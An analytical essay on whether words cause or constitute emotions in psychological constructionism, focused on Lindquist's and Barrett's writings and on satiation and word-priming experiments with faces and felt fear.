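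Their account of the mechanism is also causal. They suggest that language constitutes emotion because it activates a person's knowledge of a category, which then makes her attend more to sensations that fit it, such as another person's furrowed brow or her own beating heart. She may then suddenly see or feel anger. Since the word prompts the knowledge and the knowledge gives the sensations their meaning, it would be natural to say that the knowledge is part of the anger and the word is one of its causes. Lindquist and her co-authors avoid choosing between the word and the knowledge by writing of "linguistic concepts", a phrase that covers both.

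However, they call the extreme version of Benjamin Lee Whorf's hypothesis, that language determines all experience, untenable. For them, the remaining question is how much sensory and conceptual information each contribute to emotion. A basic emotion theorist might agree that this is a good question but doubt that it is about words.

In the bolder article, Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack often qualify the constitutive claim in the same way, giving the constitutive role to concept knowledge *supported by* language. But they also propose how a word might become part of an individual episode of emotion, drawing on the psychologist Gary Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, according to which an active word sends back signals that alter perception as it happens. They suggest that the systems for words and concepts become so entwined over a child's development that activating either a concept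 or its label tends to activate the other.

For example, suppose a man hears a colleague's remark as an insult, and his brain draws on what he knows about anger. The word "anger" would usually become active too, even if he didn't say it to himself. It would then make the colleague's scowl look more like scowls he has seen after other insults, and less like that of someone puzzling over a question. This puts the word into the episode, a step that was missing from the argument from words to concepts to emotions. But "tends to" allows for episodes in which the word stays inactive, so the hypothesis supports at most the claim that words are a usual ingredient. And two systems that activate each other may still be separate, with only one of them part of the emotion.

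Lindquist and her co-authors use a computer simulation to explain why they think children need language. Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme programmed artificial agents to sort colours into categories and name them. When each agent worked alone, it learned to tell colours apart, but its categories were unlike any other agent's. When the agents named colours to each other and adjusted after misunderstandings, they all arrived at the same categories. Lindquist and her co-authors infer that children might never learn the emotion concepts *of their culture* without communicating. The inference is reasonable, but the solitary agents formed categories too. If emotions work in the same way, a person without language might still have emotion concepts, though her neighbours wouldn't share them.

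### "Necessary, but not sufficient"

In a 2017 review with the same main title, *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist gives the clearest short statement of her position, that language is "necessary, but not sufficient" for perceptions and experiences of emotion. "Not sufficient" rules out determinism, since an emotion also needs affect. "Necessary" is a stronger claim than "helps constitute", the phrase used two years earlier, because something can help make up an emotion without being necessary for it.

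But something can be necessary without being an ingredient, as the example of parents and children shows, and Lindquist doesn't say when language is necessary. A person might need it while feeling afraid, or might have needed it only as a child, while learning what fear is. Elsewhere in the review, Lindquist calls emotion words, "and the concepts that they name", critical ingredients of emotion, which suggests she thinks language is needed during the emotion itself. However, her list of ingredients again includes concept knowledge "supported by language" and not the words.

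If language is necessary for emotion, then infants who haven't learned to speak have no emotions, only pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Lindquist doesn't draw this strict conclusion either. She writes that the emotions of infants, young children and other animals are "likely quite different" from those of adult humans. Taken literally, this means that there are emotions without language, though she may be using "emotions" loosely, since she does hold that infants and animals experience pleasure and displeasure.

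Lindquist also suggests in the review that naming a feeling can have two different effects. Sometimes it turns general displeasure into full-blown fear by making the fear stand out from other sensations. At other times it helps the person identify the feeling and calm down. Which of these happens may depend on the context and the person's goals. When a word makes fear out of displeasure, it could be an ingredient of the fear. When it calms a fear that the person already has, it acts on the emotion from outside, as in the causal reading. Lindquist may therefore need both readings to explain different episodes.

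She calls much of the evidence circumstantial and says that the field "still lacks clear causal evidence". To get it, she proposes that researchers pair sensations with words and see whether people have perceptions or experiences they could not have before. She also proposes using magnetic pulses to disrupt brain regions involved in language and looking for changes in emotion. If these experiments succeeded, they would show that words make a difference to emotions, which the causal reading also predicts. She thinks existing research already justifies the claim that the relationship between language and emotion is more than "unidirectional", meaning that people don't just use language to express emotions. That claim excludes only the non-interactive view.

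### An open question in 2021

A few years later, Lindquist and the neuroscientist Ajay Satpute made the missing distinction explicit in *At the Neural Intersection Between Language and Emotion* (Satpute and Lindquist, 2021). They concluded that, of the four views, the interactive and constitutive views were most consistent with the findings of neuroscience, with initial evidence for the constitutive view in particular. This is more cautious than claiming that language constitutes emotion, and they suggested ways to test the constitutive view further.

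They based the verdict on four claims about the brain regions that process word meaning. These regions are active during emotions, coordinate with regions involved in affect, hold information about emotions, and may be necessary for constructing emotional experience. We would expect the activity and the coordination if meaning influenced emotion from outside. The information in these regions is better evidence for the constitutive view, since it suggests that they represent something about the emotion itself and don't merely set it off. Necessity, as before, is compatible with either view. All four claims are about meaning, and people can know the meaning of "fear" partly through scenes and bodily sensations, so these regions might help constitute an emotion without the word being part of it.

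In her introduction to the journal issue in which their article appeared, Lindquist describes it as one of the major open questions whether language is separate from emotional states and "merely interactive" with them, or whether "the semantic representations supported by language" help constitute them. The two options are compatible, because the first is about language and the second is about what language supports. Someone could hold that words only interact with emotions, while the concepts that words support are part of the emotions.

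### Concepts that "seed" predictions

In their later chapter, Frye and Lindquist come close to this combination. They argue that the brain predicts its signals because preparing in advance uses less energy than reacting. On their account, brain regions that deal with memories and general knowledge, many of them in the default mode network, send predictions to regions that control the organs and muscles and to regions that receive sensations.

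Their example is a runner who briefly mistakes a stick for a snake. Her brain predicts an instance of fear, which includes a quickening heart, legs ready to run and the sight of a snake, and her body responds before she notices her mistake. Her concept of fear is involved throughout, because her brain uses it to combine these elements into a single prediction.

Words contributed earlier, when she was learning the concept that would "seed" such predictions. A seed gives rise to a plant but doesn't survive as one of its parts. If we take the metaphor seriously, words are a cause in childhood, perhaps a necessary one. On this account, words also go on helping people to organise and update what they know, so their influence doesn't end in childhood.

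Frye and Lindquist do sound constitutive in one sentence of the chapter, where they call language "a core part of emotion construction in the brain". But they say this is so *insofar as* words help people to acquire, organise and update their knowledge, and a core part of constructing something need not be part of the result. An architect, for example, is a core part of building a house but is not part of the house. The wording has also shifted since the earlier articles, in which the word was the "glue" that held the episodes of anger together. Frye and Lindquist write instead that concept knowledge binds them. They also describe the special human way of forming categories as "facilitated by language" and allow that some other animals may share it. "Facilitated" is weaker than "necessary", since people can often do without what facilitates a task.

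Frye and Lindquist quote the psychologist William Hunt, as Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack did in 2015. Hunt wrote in 1941 that the only universal element in any emotional situation was that all the subjects used a common "term of report", such as "fear". The quotation supports the constructionist claim that instances of fear share no fixed pattern. But a term of report is a word people use to describe their states to others. If Hunt was right, the word "fear" might unite the category without being part of what any of his subjects felt.

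Lindquist still seems to think that words both help to make emotions and act on them, as in the 2017 review. Her CV (Lindquist, 2023) lists a chapter with Frye, then under review, on the neural architecture "by which language constructs and regulates emotion".

### Barrett on emotions without a name

Barrett is more explicit than Lindquist about what happens when a person has no word for an emotion. In *How Emotions Are Made*, her 2017 book for general readers, she holds that people need the concept of an emotion to experience it but don't strictly need the word, because they can combine concepts they already have. An English speaker who has never heard of *Schadenfreude* can combine what she knows about pleasure, rivals and misfortune to construct the same emotion when a boastful colleague is passed over for promotion. The German word would make this easier and help her share the concept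 with others.

This is a constitutive claim about concepts and a causal one about words. It fits Barrett and Lida's view that a shared goal can unite the instances of a category. Gendron and Barrett describe an emotional event as two people trying, from moment to moment, to make sense of each other's changing states. They call it conceptual synchrony when the two come to understand the event in the same way, and they think language is central to it. A woman might take her husband's silence for anger when he is only worried. If he says "I'm worried", his word helps her understand the silence as he does.

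Barrett's position may conflict less than it seems to with Lindquist's 2009 statement that people conceptualise their feelings as the emotions their language encodes. English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, but its speakers can express the idea in a phrase such as "pleasure in a rival's misfortune", and Lindquist might count this as encoding it. English speakers have also probably learned the concepts of pleasure and misfortune through language. So Barrett's claim that people can have an emotion without a specific word for it doesn't show that they could have it without *any* words. In her introduction to the 2021 journal issue, Lindquist cites Barrett and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux as arguing that distinct, conscious emotions appeared only with brain structures and functions unique to our species. Barrett can therefore think that an English speaker feels *Schadenfreude* and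 still doubt that a dog does.

### Constructionists who manage without words

A psychologist can be a constructionist without giving language any special role. In a note to her 2009 article, Lindquist counted several earlier theorists as constructionists, from William James and Wilhelm Wundt to James Russell, because they thought that emotions come from more basic psychological parts. In 2015, she and her co-authors named Russell, Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, and William Cunningham and his colleagues as fellow constructionists who also think that people use concept knowledge to make sense of their feelings. But her team presented the role of language as a specific prediction of Conceptual Act Theory.

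Russell, who developed the idea of core affect, thinks of an episode of fear as a collection of events, such as a change in core affect, a judgment about what caused it and an attempt to get away. The episode counts as fear if the collection is similar enough to people's everyday idea of fear. A person may also categorise herself as afraid, but on Russell's account this is one more component, and the others can occur without it. Russell takes the effects of emotion words seriously, having worked with Lindquist and Barrett on an early experiment on how they affect the perception of faces, but he does not build his theory of emotion around them.

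Clore and Ortony give the most weight to how a person understands her situation. On their account, distress is displeasure about something bad that has happened, and fear is displeasure at the prospect of something bad. A traveller whose plane starts to shake needs to understand that it might crash, but it is hard to see why she would need the word "fear". Cunningham and his colleagues derive emotional states from how affect changes over time, so displeasure that someone expects to get worse differs from displeasure that is already easing. On both accounts, something other than an emotion word can distinguish fear from other unpleasant states.

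Lindquist's 2017 review blurred this difference by attributing the claim that language is necessary to "psychological constructionist views" in general. The description she and her co-authors gave in 2015 is more accurate. Evidence against a role for words would be a problem for her theory and, to a lesser degree, for Barrett's, but it would not affect most of Russell's theory or of Clore and Ortony's.

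In the same review she sorts some non-constructionists by their views of language. She reads Ekman and Cordaro as holding that people label emotions after the fact, and Reisenzein and Junge as treating words as stimuli that elicit emotions. That leaves out Reisenzein and Junge's larger claim that human emotions require a language of thought. She describes the appraisal theorist Agnes Moors as agnostic. That position makes sense for an appraisal theory, since a person could judge a situation dangerous with or without words, and the judgment would lead to the same emotion.

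### Which reading they have settled on

Constructionists in the tradition of Barrett and Lindquist have consistently held that concept knowledge is an ingredient of emotion. In every text from 2009 onwards, Lindquist either lists it as one or describes it as what gives sensations their meaning. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, including Lindquist, reaffirmed this in 2025 when they rejected a division of labour with basic emotion theory. In a 2026 example from West, Mulligan and Lindquist, a hiker needs her knowledge of snakes and fear to become afraid, but their explanation doesn't require her to have the word "fear" in mind.

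Constructionists are less settled about words than about concepts. In 2009 Lindquist claimed that language itself is the ingredient, and in 2017 she called it necessary. In 2021 she treated the choice between interaction and constitution as open, and with Frye she has since described words mainly as how people acquire and revise their concepts. Her claims have not weakened steadily, since the boldest and most cautious formulations of 2015 came out together. The position that best fits all of these texts, and Barrett's, is that emotions contain concepts, that people learn most of these concepts through words, and that the words are often active again when people use the concepts. By the standards of the previous section, this is a constitutive reading of concepts and a mostly causal reading of words.

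A constructionist could object that the word and the concept always occur together in a healthy adult. If activating the concept of anger also activates the word, and the word in turn affects the concept, it may seem pointless to ask which of them is part of the emotion. But some patients lose words and keep much of what they knew. Lindquist's stronger claims imply that such patients lack specific emotions, whereas her weaker ones, like Barrett's, imply this only if the patients lose the concepts too. To refute the view that constructionists more consistently defend, researchers would have to find a patient who had lost the concepts of anger and fear but still felt the difference between them.

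## Experiments that block or supply emotion words while people look at faces

Psychologists can study the effects of losing a word in healthy people as well as in people with brain damage. They can ask a healthy participant to repeat "anger" until the word loses much of its meaning for her, then show her a scowling face. They can also give her the word just before the face appears. If words only name emotions that people have already seen, neither procedure should change what she sees.

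### Repeating a word until its meaning fades

Someone who says "anger" aloud thirty times in a row usually starts to hear it as an odd noise. Psychologists have known about this effect, called semantic satiation, since at least 1907. In a typical experiment, a word appears on a screen for half a second, the participant says it, and a fifth of a second later it appears again. This happens thirty times on some trials and three times on others. Immediately afterwards, the participant makes a decision that involves the word, and is usually slower after thirty repetitions than after three. Lewis and Ellis (2000) found this delay with people's names in *Satiation in name and face recognition*, and Lindquist and her colleagues modelled their procedure on that study.

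Researchers disagree about what repeating a word does. On one account, meanings form a network in which thinking of one makes related ones easier to reach. Repeating "anger" briefly makes its meaning harder to reach, and the difficulty may spread to "sad" and "fear". Tian and Huber proposed in 2010 that repetition weakens only the connection between a word's sound and its meaning, so the participant still recognises the sound and still knows what anger is, but the sound no longer brings that knowledge to mind. Lindquist's group adopted this account in *The role of language in emotion*.

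Other researchers think that satiation mostly tires perception and that meaning suffers only as a result. *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation* reviews the evidence on both sides. In one set of experiments, people judged whether two words were related in meaning, and their advantage on related pairs was smaller after they had seen one of the words 22 times than after they had seen it twice. Repeating a word unrelated to the pair did not have this effect, and neither did repetition when people judged whether words rhymed, which suggests that meaning itself is involved. Brain recordings also support this. The N400 is an electrical response that is larger when a word does not fit what came before, and, according to *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception*, Kounios and colleagues found that it differed less between related and unrelated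 words after thirty repetitions. But Lewis and Ellis also produced satiation by repeatedly showing people the same face, so it does not happen only to words.

In the control condition, saying "anger" three times makes its meaning easier to access, an effect psychologists call priming. If people do worse after thirty repetitions than after three, thirty repetitions may have hurt their performance, or three may have improved it.

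### Matching two faces

*Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments on undergraduates. In the first, 53 students said an emotion word three or thirty times and then decided whether a posed face matched it. When it did, they took 1,362 milliseconds after thirty repetitions and 1,306 after three. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is weak evidence about perception because the task also depended on the word's meaning. The non-interactive reading predicts the same delay, since a student who has temporarily lost access to the meaning of "fear" should be slower to decide whether a face matches the word, even if she sees the fear normally.

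In the second experiment, forty students said a word such as "anger" either three or thirty times, saw photographs of two different people, and decided whether the two faces showed the same emotion. The question did not include the word. The researchers used anger, fear, sadness and disgust, and left out happiness because students could have picked it out simply as the only pleasant emotion. When both faces showed the emotion the students had just named, they took 953 milliseconds after thirty repetitions and 918 after three, again a reliable difference. They were also right slightly less often after thirty repetitions (68 per cent instead of 72), though that drop could easily be chance (p = .09).

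In the third experiment, 37 students had only 854 milliseconds to answer, so that any difficulty would appear as errors instead of delay. They got 36 per cent right after thirty repetitions and about 42 per cent after three (p = .10). Both scores are below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, probably because late answers counted as wrong, and students in the second experiment had needed more than 900 milliseconds on average. Barrett's *Emotion concepts shape experience*, an online note to *How Emotions Are Made*, quotes the book's account of such a result, that performance "dropped to a dismal 36 percent". This could mislead readers into thinking that satiation left people unable to recognise two angry faces as alike, when accuracy was already low after three repetitions.

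If losing the meaning of "anger" makes anger harder to see, then satiating "anger" should interfere more with angry faces than with sad ones. In the second experiment, students were 35 milliseconds slower when the satiated word fitted both faces and 17 milliseconds slower when it fitted neither. The researchers treated the 35-millisecond delay as real and the 17-millisecond delay as chance, but the two delays did not differ significantly from each other (p = .46), and neither did those in the first experiment. The effect of repetition depended reliably on the word only in the third experiment (p = .02).

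Lindquist and colleagues explained a general effect by the closeness in meaning of words like "anger" and "sad", since satiating one could make the other harder to reach. But boredom or fatigue would also slow every judgment, and none of the three experiments had students repeat a word unrelated to emotion. The researchers recommended testing a word like "car".

Even taken at face value, the results fit poorly with the claim that nobody perceives anger unless the word or its meaning is active. Students who had satiated "anger" still matched angry faces, and took less than four per cent longer to do so. A defender could answer that satiation weakens a meaning without removing it. The experiments therefore do not refute the claim, but they do not support it either. In 2006 the researchers concluded only that their results supported "a weak version" of linguistic relativity, in which language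 shapes how people perceive a reality that already exists. The next year, *Language as context for the perception of emotion*, by Barrett, Lindquist and Gendron, described language as a context for perceiving emotion. By 2013 Lindquist and Gendron were citing the 2006 results, along with newer ones, as evidence that language is constitutive.

### A face that no longer primes itself

The most important newer result came from an attempt to answer an objection to the matching task. A student who sees two scowls might silently label both "angry" and then press the key for "same". Satiation would slow this labelling without changing how she saw the faces. In *Emotion Words Shape Emotion Percepts*, Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues (2012) looked for a measure that labelling could not affect.

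The experimenters used the fact that people respond faster to a picture they have just seen, because the visual system has recently processed it. Suppose a student repeats the word "anger" until its meaning temporarily fades, sees a scowling face, and a moment later, when the meaning has returned, sees the same photograph again. If the word contributes to how she sees the face, her brain will have processed the photograph differently the two times, and her second response should speed up less than it otherwise would.

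In a first study, 60 students saw a face for a twentieth of a second and then picked it out from a weaker and a stronger version of the same expression. They were slower after thirty repetitions of the emotion word than after three. The test was rough because students chose the wrong face on 37 per cent of trials, three repetitions were again the control, and the task relied on memory, so words might have affected how students remembered the face rather than how they saw it.

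The second study had a better design. On each trial, 48 students repeated a word, saw a face for a quarter of a second, then saw a scrambled image and a second face. They judged whether the second person's eyes were close together or far apart, which had nothing to do with emotion. In the control condition, they repeated an irrelevant abstract word, such as "future" or "idea", thirty times, so that they talked equally long in both conditions. After a control word, students answered 119 milliseconds faster when the second photograph was identical to the first than when it showed someone else with another emotion. After the relevant emotion word, the advantage was only 40 milliseconds, which was not reliably more than zero. Students were no faster when a different person showed the same emotion, so the speedup came from seeing the same picture again, not from thinking of the same emotion category.

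This is the strongest evidence in the satiation experiments against the non-interactive reading, because it answers both the fatigue objection and the objection about silent labelling. But a third condition, in which students said an irrelevant word 27 times and then the emotion word three times, complicates the result. The emotion word should have been easy to access, so the second photograph should have given the full boost, but the gain was 51 milliseconds and the researchers found no reliable priming. They suggested that the sudden change of word had slowed everyone down, and did not analyse the condition further. They may be right, but the boost survived only when students had not said an emotion word, so saying "anger" just before seeing an angry face might disturb the priming whether or not the word has lost its meaning.

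The two sets of experiments also make assumptions about how long satiation lasts that are hard to reconcile. In the 2006 experiments, faces appeared about 700 milliseconds after the last repetition, and satiation was assumed to affect judgments that took nearly another second. Gendron and colleagues needed satiation to have worn off 600 to 800 milliseconds after the last repetition, since otherwise students would have seen both photographs while the word was satiated. Satiation may fade gradually enough for both assumptions to be roughly true, but neither team reported measuring separately how long it lasted.

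Even a clean result would leave open how the word affected perception of the face. One possibility is attention. *Gender Word Semantic Satiation Inhibits Facial Gender Information Processing* describes recordings of the brain's electrical activity while people looked at faces after satiating gender words. Satiation interfered first with attention and only afterwards with processing of the face's structure. If the same happens with emotion words, they may affect perception by directing attention, which would fit the causal reading.

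The gender result also indicates that a satiation effect does not show that a category depends on its word. The faces of men and women differ physically in fairly regular ways, yet satiating the gender words still interfered. A satiation effect for anger is therefore weak support for the argument that angry faces, unlike apples, vary too much to form a category without a word.

### Other ways of making people worse at matching

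Portch (2016), in *The role played by language in the interpretation of emotional facial expressions*, ran the controls that the 2006 team had asked for. In her doctoral experiments, participants repeated emotion words, neutral words or made-up words and then judged whether two faces showed the same emotion. As in 2006, they did worse after thirty repetitions than after three, but this happened with all three kinds of word, and also after two activities that involved no language. Portch concluded that the decline probably has a cause unrelated to meaning, such as uncertainty about how to respond.

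She also found that saying an emotion word helped people when it matched both faces, whether they had repeated it three times or thirty. This is hard to reconcile with satiation, because if thirty repetitions of "anger" had made its meaning inaccessible, the word should have stopped helping.

Her findings appear in a thesis, which carries less weight than a journal article would. They still seriously weaken the matching evidence, because she found a general effect of repetition that the original experiments could not rule out. They weaken the priming result less, because that experiment already compared emotion words with thirty repetitions of an irrelevant word.

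Psychologists have also blocked words through verbal interference. In satiation, people repeat one word until its meaning becomes hard to access, while in verbal interference they say many different words, which leaves them less able to use any others. Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff tested verbal interference with both colours and faces in 2000. People usually find it easier to tell a happy face from a sad one than to tell two sad faces apart, even when the physical differences are equally large, an advantage called categorical perception. This advantage disappeared when people said a series of emotion words aloud.

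The people in that experiment could still see the faces, but they lost the extra help they usually got from the boundary between happy and sad. Words may normally sharpen that boundary while people look. Alternatively, people may remember the first face as "sad" and the second as "happy", then compare the two words. In that case, interference would remove a useful strategy without changing how either face looked. Portch makes a similar suggestion about her own finding that matching labels helped.

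Interference and satiation may also be hard to separate in practice. In the 2006 experiments, students performed poorly when the word they had said did not fit the faces, whether they had said it three or thirty times, and the researchers attributed this to interference. They argued that satiation was a separate effect because repeating a relevant word thirty times impaired performance more than repeating it three times. That argument depends on the word-specific differences, which were reliable in only one of the three experiments.

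### Supplying the word

Most studies of how people read faces have supplied emotion words without treating them as an experimental variable. A participant sees a posed scowl and chooses from a list such as "anger", "fear" and "disgust". Lindquist and Gendron report that people usually choose the intended word more than 63 per cent of the time from a list, but produce it only 7.5 to 54 per cent of the time when they must think of a word themselves. If the list includes "disgust" but not "anger", people may call a scowl disgust. Critics say that a list only reminds people what a clear signal means. Lindquist and Gendron reply that adding wrong words should then do no harm, yet accuracy was generally very low in a 1924 study with up to 18 wrong labels.

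That reply is not very convincing, because people who saw a shade of blue clearly would also make mistakes if they had to choose its name from nineteen similar colour names. In all these studies participants respond with a word, so the available words could change their responses without changing how the faces looked.

Erik Nook, Lindquist and Jamil Zaki found in 2015 that people match faces to words more easily than to other faces. This fits the idea that a word helps people recognise an expression, though a word is also simpler to take in than a second person's face. The more revealing finding was that people with more alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, did worse at recognising emotions from faces alone, but not when the experimenters gave them emotion words.

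A person who had no concept of sadness would gain little from reading the word "sad", so these people probably had the concepts but did not readily use them when looking at a face until the word prompted them to. We would expect this on the causal reading, and it also fits the view that a word is one usual ingredient among several. It counts against the view that words do nothing until after people have recognised the emotion, unless the word only made the answer easier to work out. In their 2015 article on whether language does more than communicate emotion, Lindquist and colleagues cite related work in which Cook and colleagues attribute autistic people's difficulty in reading emotions in faces to alexithymia.

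Emotion words can also bias people's memory for faces, as Doyle and Lindquist reported in 2018. In 2009, Halberstadt and colleagues had similarly found that when people saw blends of two expressions, the word affected which blend they thought they had seen. Gendron and colleagues point out that such findings are limited because memory is partly reconstruction. A person may see a face accurately and use the word only later, when trying to recall it. Eyewitnesses can likewise be led to misremember the colour of a car they saw correctly.

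A word might also help only by bringing a situation to mind. "Sadness" might make people think of a funeral, and that thought might help them see the face as sad. Doyle, Gendron and Lindquist, in *Language is a Unique Context for Emotion Perception*, compared words with scenes. In an online experiment with 164 Americans, each trial began with a word ("Sadness" or "Disgust"), a scene such as a dying elderly person or an infected wound, or a blank rectangle. A sad or disgusted face followed for 300 milliseconds. Participants then saw the same person with both expressions and picked the one they had just seen. They were right 93.5 per cent of the time after a word, 89.2 per cent after a scene and 90.5 per cent after the blank.

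Since participants had seen many scenes but only two words, the researchers repeated the experiment with 171 people, using five scenes and five words for each emotion. Participants were still most accurate with words, at 92.6 per cent correct against 90.0 with scenes and 90.9 with blanks. The benefit came from the ordinary words "sadness" and "disgust", while rarer ones such as "anguish" and "repulsion" were not reliably better than a blank. There was no overall effect on speed in either experiment. Doyle and colleagues suggest that a word prepares people for many aspects of an emotion, including feelings, sounds and behaviour, whereas a scene prepares them for one situation.

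These gains are small and have another possible explanation. On every trial that the researchers analysed, the word matched the face that followed it, so a participant who missed the face could have answered correctly by choosing the one that fitted the word. To discourage this, the researchers used a neutral face on a quarter of the trials, where following the word would lead to a mistake, but they excluded those trials from the analysis. They acknowledge that people may have used the labels to do the task and reply that the task did not require it, but people often use hints they do not need.

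The researchers' own data support a better reply. Scenes predicted the right answer as reliably as words did, yet they helped no more than a blank. If participants were just looking for hints, they should have used the scenes too. This reply is somewhat persuasive, though participants can tell which of two faces to pick more quickly from a word than from a picture of a hospital room. Researchers could settle the question by making the word wrong as often as it was right, so that it gave no information about the answer.

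The best test of whether words can create a category uses expressions that people have no words for. In 2010, Fugate, Gouzoules and Barrett showed adults photographs of chimpanzees making faces, such as baring their teeth or screaming. Some of the adults learned a nonsense word for each expression, while others only looked at the pictures. The researchers then blended one expression gradually into another and asked people which pairs of blends looked alike. Only the people who had learned the words showed categorical perception, with a boundary about halfway between the two expressions.

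This result supports a role for words in building categories of expression, since people who learned the names gained a boundary they did not have before. But the learners could also tell from the names which pictures belonged together, and the comparison group did not have this information. Sorting the pictures into two coloured boxes might have produced the same boundary. In that case, learning the categories would be what mattered, and words would be a convenient way to teach them, as Barrett's view of *Schadenfreude* allows. The learners may also have compared the names silently when judging the blends, as people may do with "happy" and "sad". And the experiment cannot show that the name played a part each time someone recognised a scream.

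### How a word could change what someone sees

Constructionists explain most of these results with Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, in which an active word alters perception as it happens. Seeing a scowl would activate the word "anger", which would make the visual system respond more strongly to the lowered brows. The scowl would then look angrier and activate "anger" further. This loop could run in a fraction of a second, before the viewer was aware of choosing a word.

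This mechanism needs fast connections from the parts of the brain that handle meaning back to the parts that handle sight. Lindquist and colleagues point to connections between early sensory regions and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that they associate with word meaning. They also cite experiments by Lupyan and colleagues in which hearing a word helped people detect pictures they would otherwise have missed. Words may be especially good at this because they stay the same while the things they name vary. For example, the word "dog" fits dogs of every size, whereas one dog's bark suggests a dog of a certain size.

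On the label-feedback hypothesis, supplying a word increases the feedback and satiating it reduces the feedback, so one mechanism accounts for both kinds of experiment. To test this, Portch had participants repeat an emotion word or a neutral one and then say whether a very briefly shown face had an emotional expression. Emotion words did not help, even when they fitted the expression closely. This result counts against the hypothesis, but the test may have been too easy. Deciding whether a face has *any* expression only requires noticing that it is not neutral, and the word "anger" should help more when the choice is between anger and disgust.

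If labels do feed back into perception, the non-interactive reading is false for the perceptions they affect. The causal reading describes this feedback most naturally. The constitutive reading would fit better if the perception of anger were the whole feedback loop, including the word, but the experiments do not test whether it is.

### Seeing and deciding

Several of these objections depend on whether words change how a face looks or only what people decide about it afterwards. The eye-distance task is the best behavioural attempt to answer this, because students had no reason to decide anything about emotion. In a brain imaging study, Fox and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and measured activity in visual areas that respond less when the same thing appears twice. The response fell when people judged that the two faces showed the same emotion, even if the poses were of different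 emotions, and recovered when they judged the emotions to be different. Activity in these areas therefore followed the category that people reported, not just the picture. Gendron and colleagues accept that this does not show that language was responsible, because concepts could shape vision without words.

Keuken and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the left frontal lobe involved in word meaning, and people became slower at choosing a word for the emotion in a pair of eyes. Because the task was to choose a word, this result has the same problem as those from tasks that use lists of emotion words. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the region may be more important for explicit judgments about emotion than for seeing emotion.

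These experiments are also limited because most use posed photographs in which every angry person scowls. Fugate, Gendron and colleagues adopt Russell's phrase "blue-ribbon" for such textbook cases and point out that in most episodes people's faces are much less informative. Constructionists can therefore argue that posed faces understate the role of words, since someone looking at a scowl needs little help to see anger. That prediction is reasonable and could be tested with photographs of people in ordinary anger, but the small effects found so far are not evidence for it.

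### The word or the concept

Constructionists sometimes describe satiation as blocking a word and sometimes as blocking a concept. The 2006 article describes it as making an emotion concept temporarily inaccessible. The 2012 article refers to emotion words in its title but concludes that emotion concepts help construct what people see. Which description is right depends on how satiation works.

If Tian and Huber are right, the student who has satiated "anger" keeps her concept of anger and loses only the usual link from the word to the concept. A scowl can still bring the concept to mind. A large loss in performance would then show that the word does something the concept cannot do alone, whereas we would expect a small delay if the word is one of several ways to reach the same knowledge. The delays in the matching experiments were small, which on this account would favour a modest causal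 role for words.

If repeating "anger" makes its meaning hard to reach, and the difficulty spreads to related meanings, then the experiments are mainly about concepts. They would support the view, which both Lindquist and Barrett accept, that people use concepts when they see emotions in faces. They would not show whether a word contributes anything beyond its meaning. The 2006 article raises the further possibility that knowing what anger is partly consists in re-enacting how an angry face looks or feels to make, and that repeating the word dampens this re-enactment. In that case, satiating the word would briefly disable part of the concept, and the word would be only the means of doing so.

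An experiment could separate these possibilities by satiating "anger" and then reminding the participant of anger without words, such as with a short silent film of a quarrel. If her perception of angry faces recovered, the word would be replaceable, either as the weaker constitutive reading in the table of predictions describes or as a cause whose effect something else could also produce. If it did not recover, either the repetition had disabled the concept as well, or the word contributed something that no other reminder could. The satiation experiments of 2006 and 2012 did not include such a reminder.

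## Experiments and brain imaging on words and felt emotion

Words may change what people see in a face without changing what they feel, and constructionists have been more cautious in their claims about feeling. In 2026, West and colleagues acknowledged that there was still relatively little research on what happens to felt emotion when people cannot access their emotion concepts. Such studies are difficult because it is hard to produce the same bodily sensations in everyone, and because asking people what they feel introduces the emotion words whose effect the experimenter wants to study.

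### A story about fear, then unpleasant music

Lindquist and Barrett's *Constructing Emotion* (2008) was an early attempt to get round these problems. They showed 108 students a photograph of two men talking. One looked slightly frightened, with wide eyes and splayed hands, and the other slightly angry, with narrowed eyes and a fist. Some students told a story about the frightened man and some about the angry one. The rest saw the picture with the hands cropped out and made up a conversation about the trees of New England.

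Each student then listened to music while imagining a scene of her own choosing. Half heard emotive music and imagined something unpleasant and agitating, while the other half heard neutral music and imagined something neutral. They tracked their feelings on a computer grid, with pleasantness on one axis and arousal on the other, until they had stayed in the intended part for four or five minutes. They then read a list of fifty risky activities, such as frequent binge drinking or regularly cycling without a helmet, and marked the ones they would be likely to do. Lindquist and Barrett predicted that only students with both unpleasant arousal and a recently used concept of fear would become afraid and so avoid risks.

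Lindquist and Barrett asked students which risky activities they would do, rather than whether they were afraid. Students who had just told a story about fear might have called themselves "fearful" simply because the word was on their minds. The measure relies on a distinction between noticing an emotion in oneself ("I am afraid") and experiencing it as a fact about the world (the motorway looks deadly). On their account, experiencing the world as threatening is one way of being afraid, not a cause of fear. The table gives the average number of risky activities that students in each group said they would do.

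| Story the students told | Unpleasant music and scene | Neutral music and scene |
|---|---|---|
| About the frightened man | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| About the angry man | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| About trees | 25.7 | 22.6 |

Among students in an unpleasant, agitated state, those who had told the fear story accepted about five fewer risks than the others. The story had no such effect on calm students, so it is unlikely that thinking about fear simply made every activity look more dangerous. The story also did not affect the scenes students said they had imagined, so they were probably not just reliving a frightening memory the story had brought back.

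But the evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. The overall interaction between story and music narrowly missed the usual threshold for reliability (p < .058), although a contrast planned in advance to test the predicted pattern passed it (p < .01). That contrast tests the pattern across all six groups, so it doesn't establish that the supposedly frightened students differed from each of the others. They accepted only two fewer risks than calm students who had talked about trees, and about one fewer than calm students who had told the anger story. Much of the pattern comes from the other agitated students, who accepted three or four *more* risks than their calm counterparts. One could therefore say that unpleasant agitation made students bolder unless they had been thinking about fear.

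The agitation was also less neutral than the theory requires. The scenes that students imagined in the unpleasant condition contained some fear and some anger, far more of both than the scenes in the neutral condition. A basic emotion theorist could say that the music and imagery had already produced a little of each emotion, and that the story made one of them dominant.

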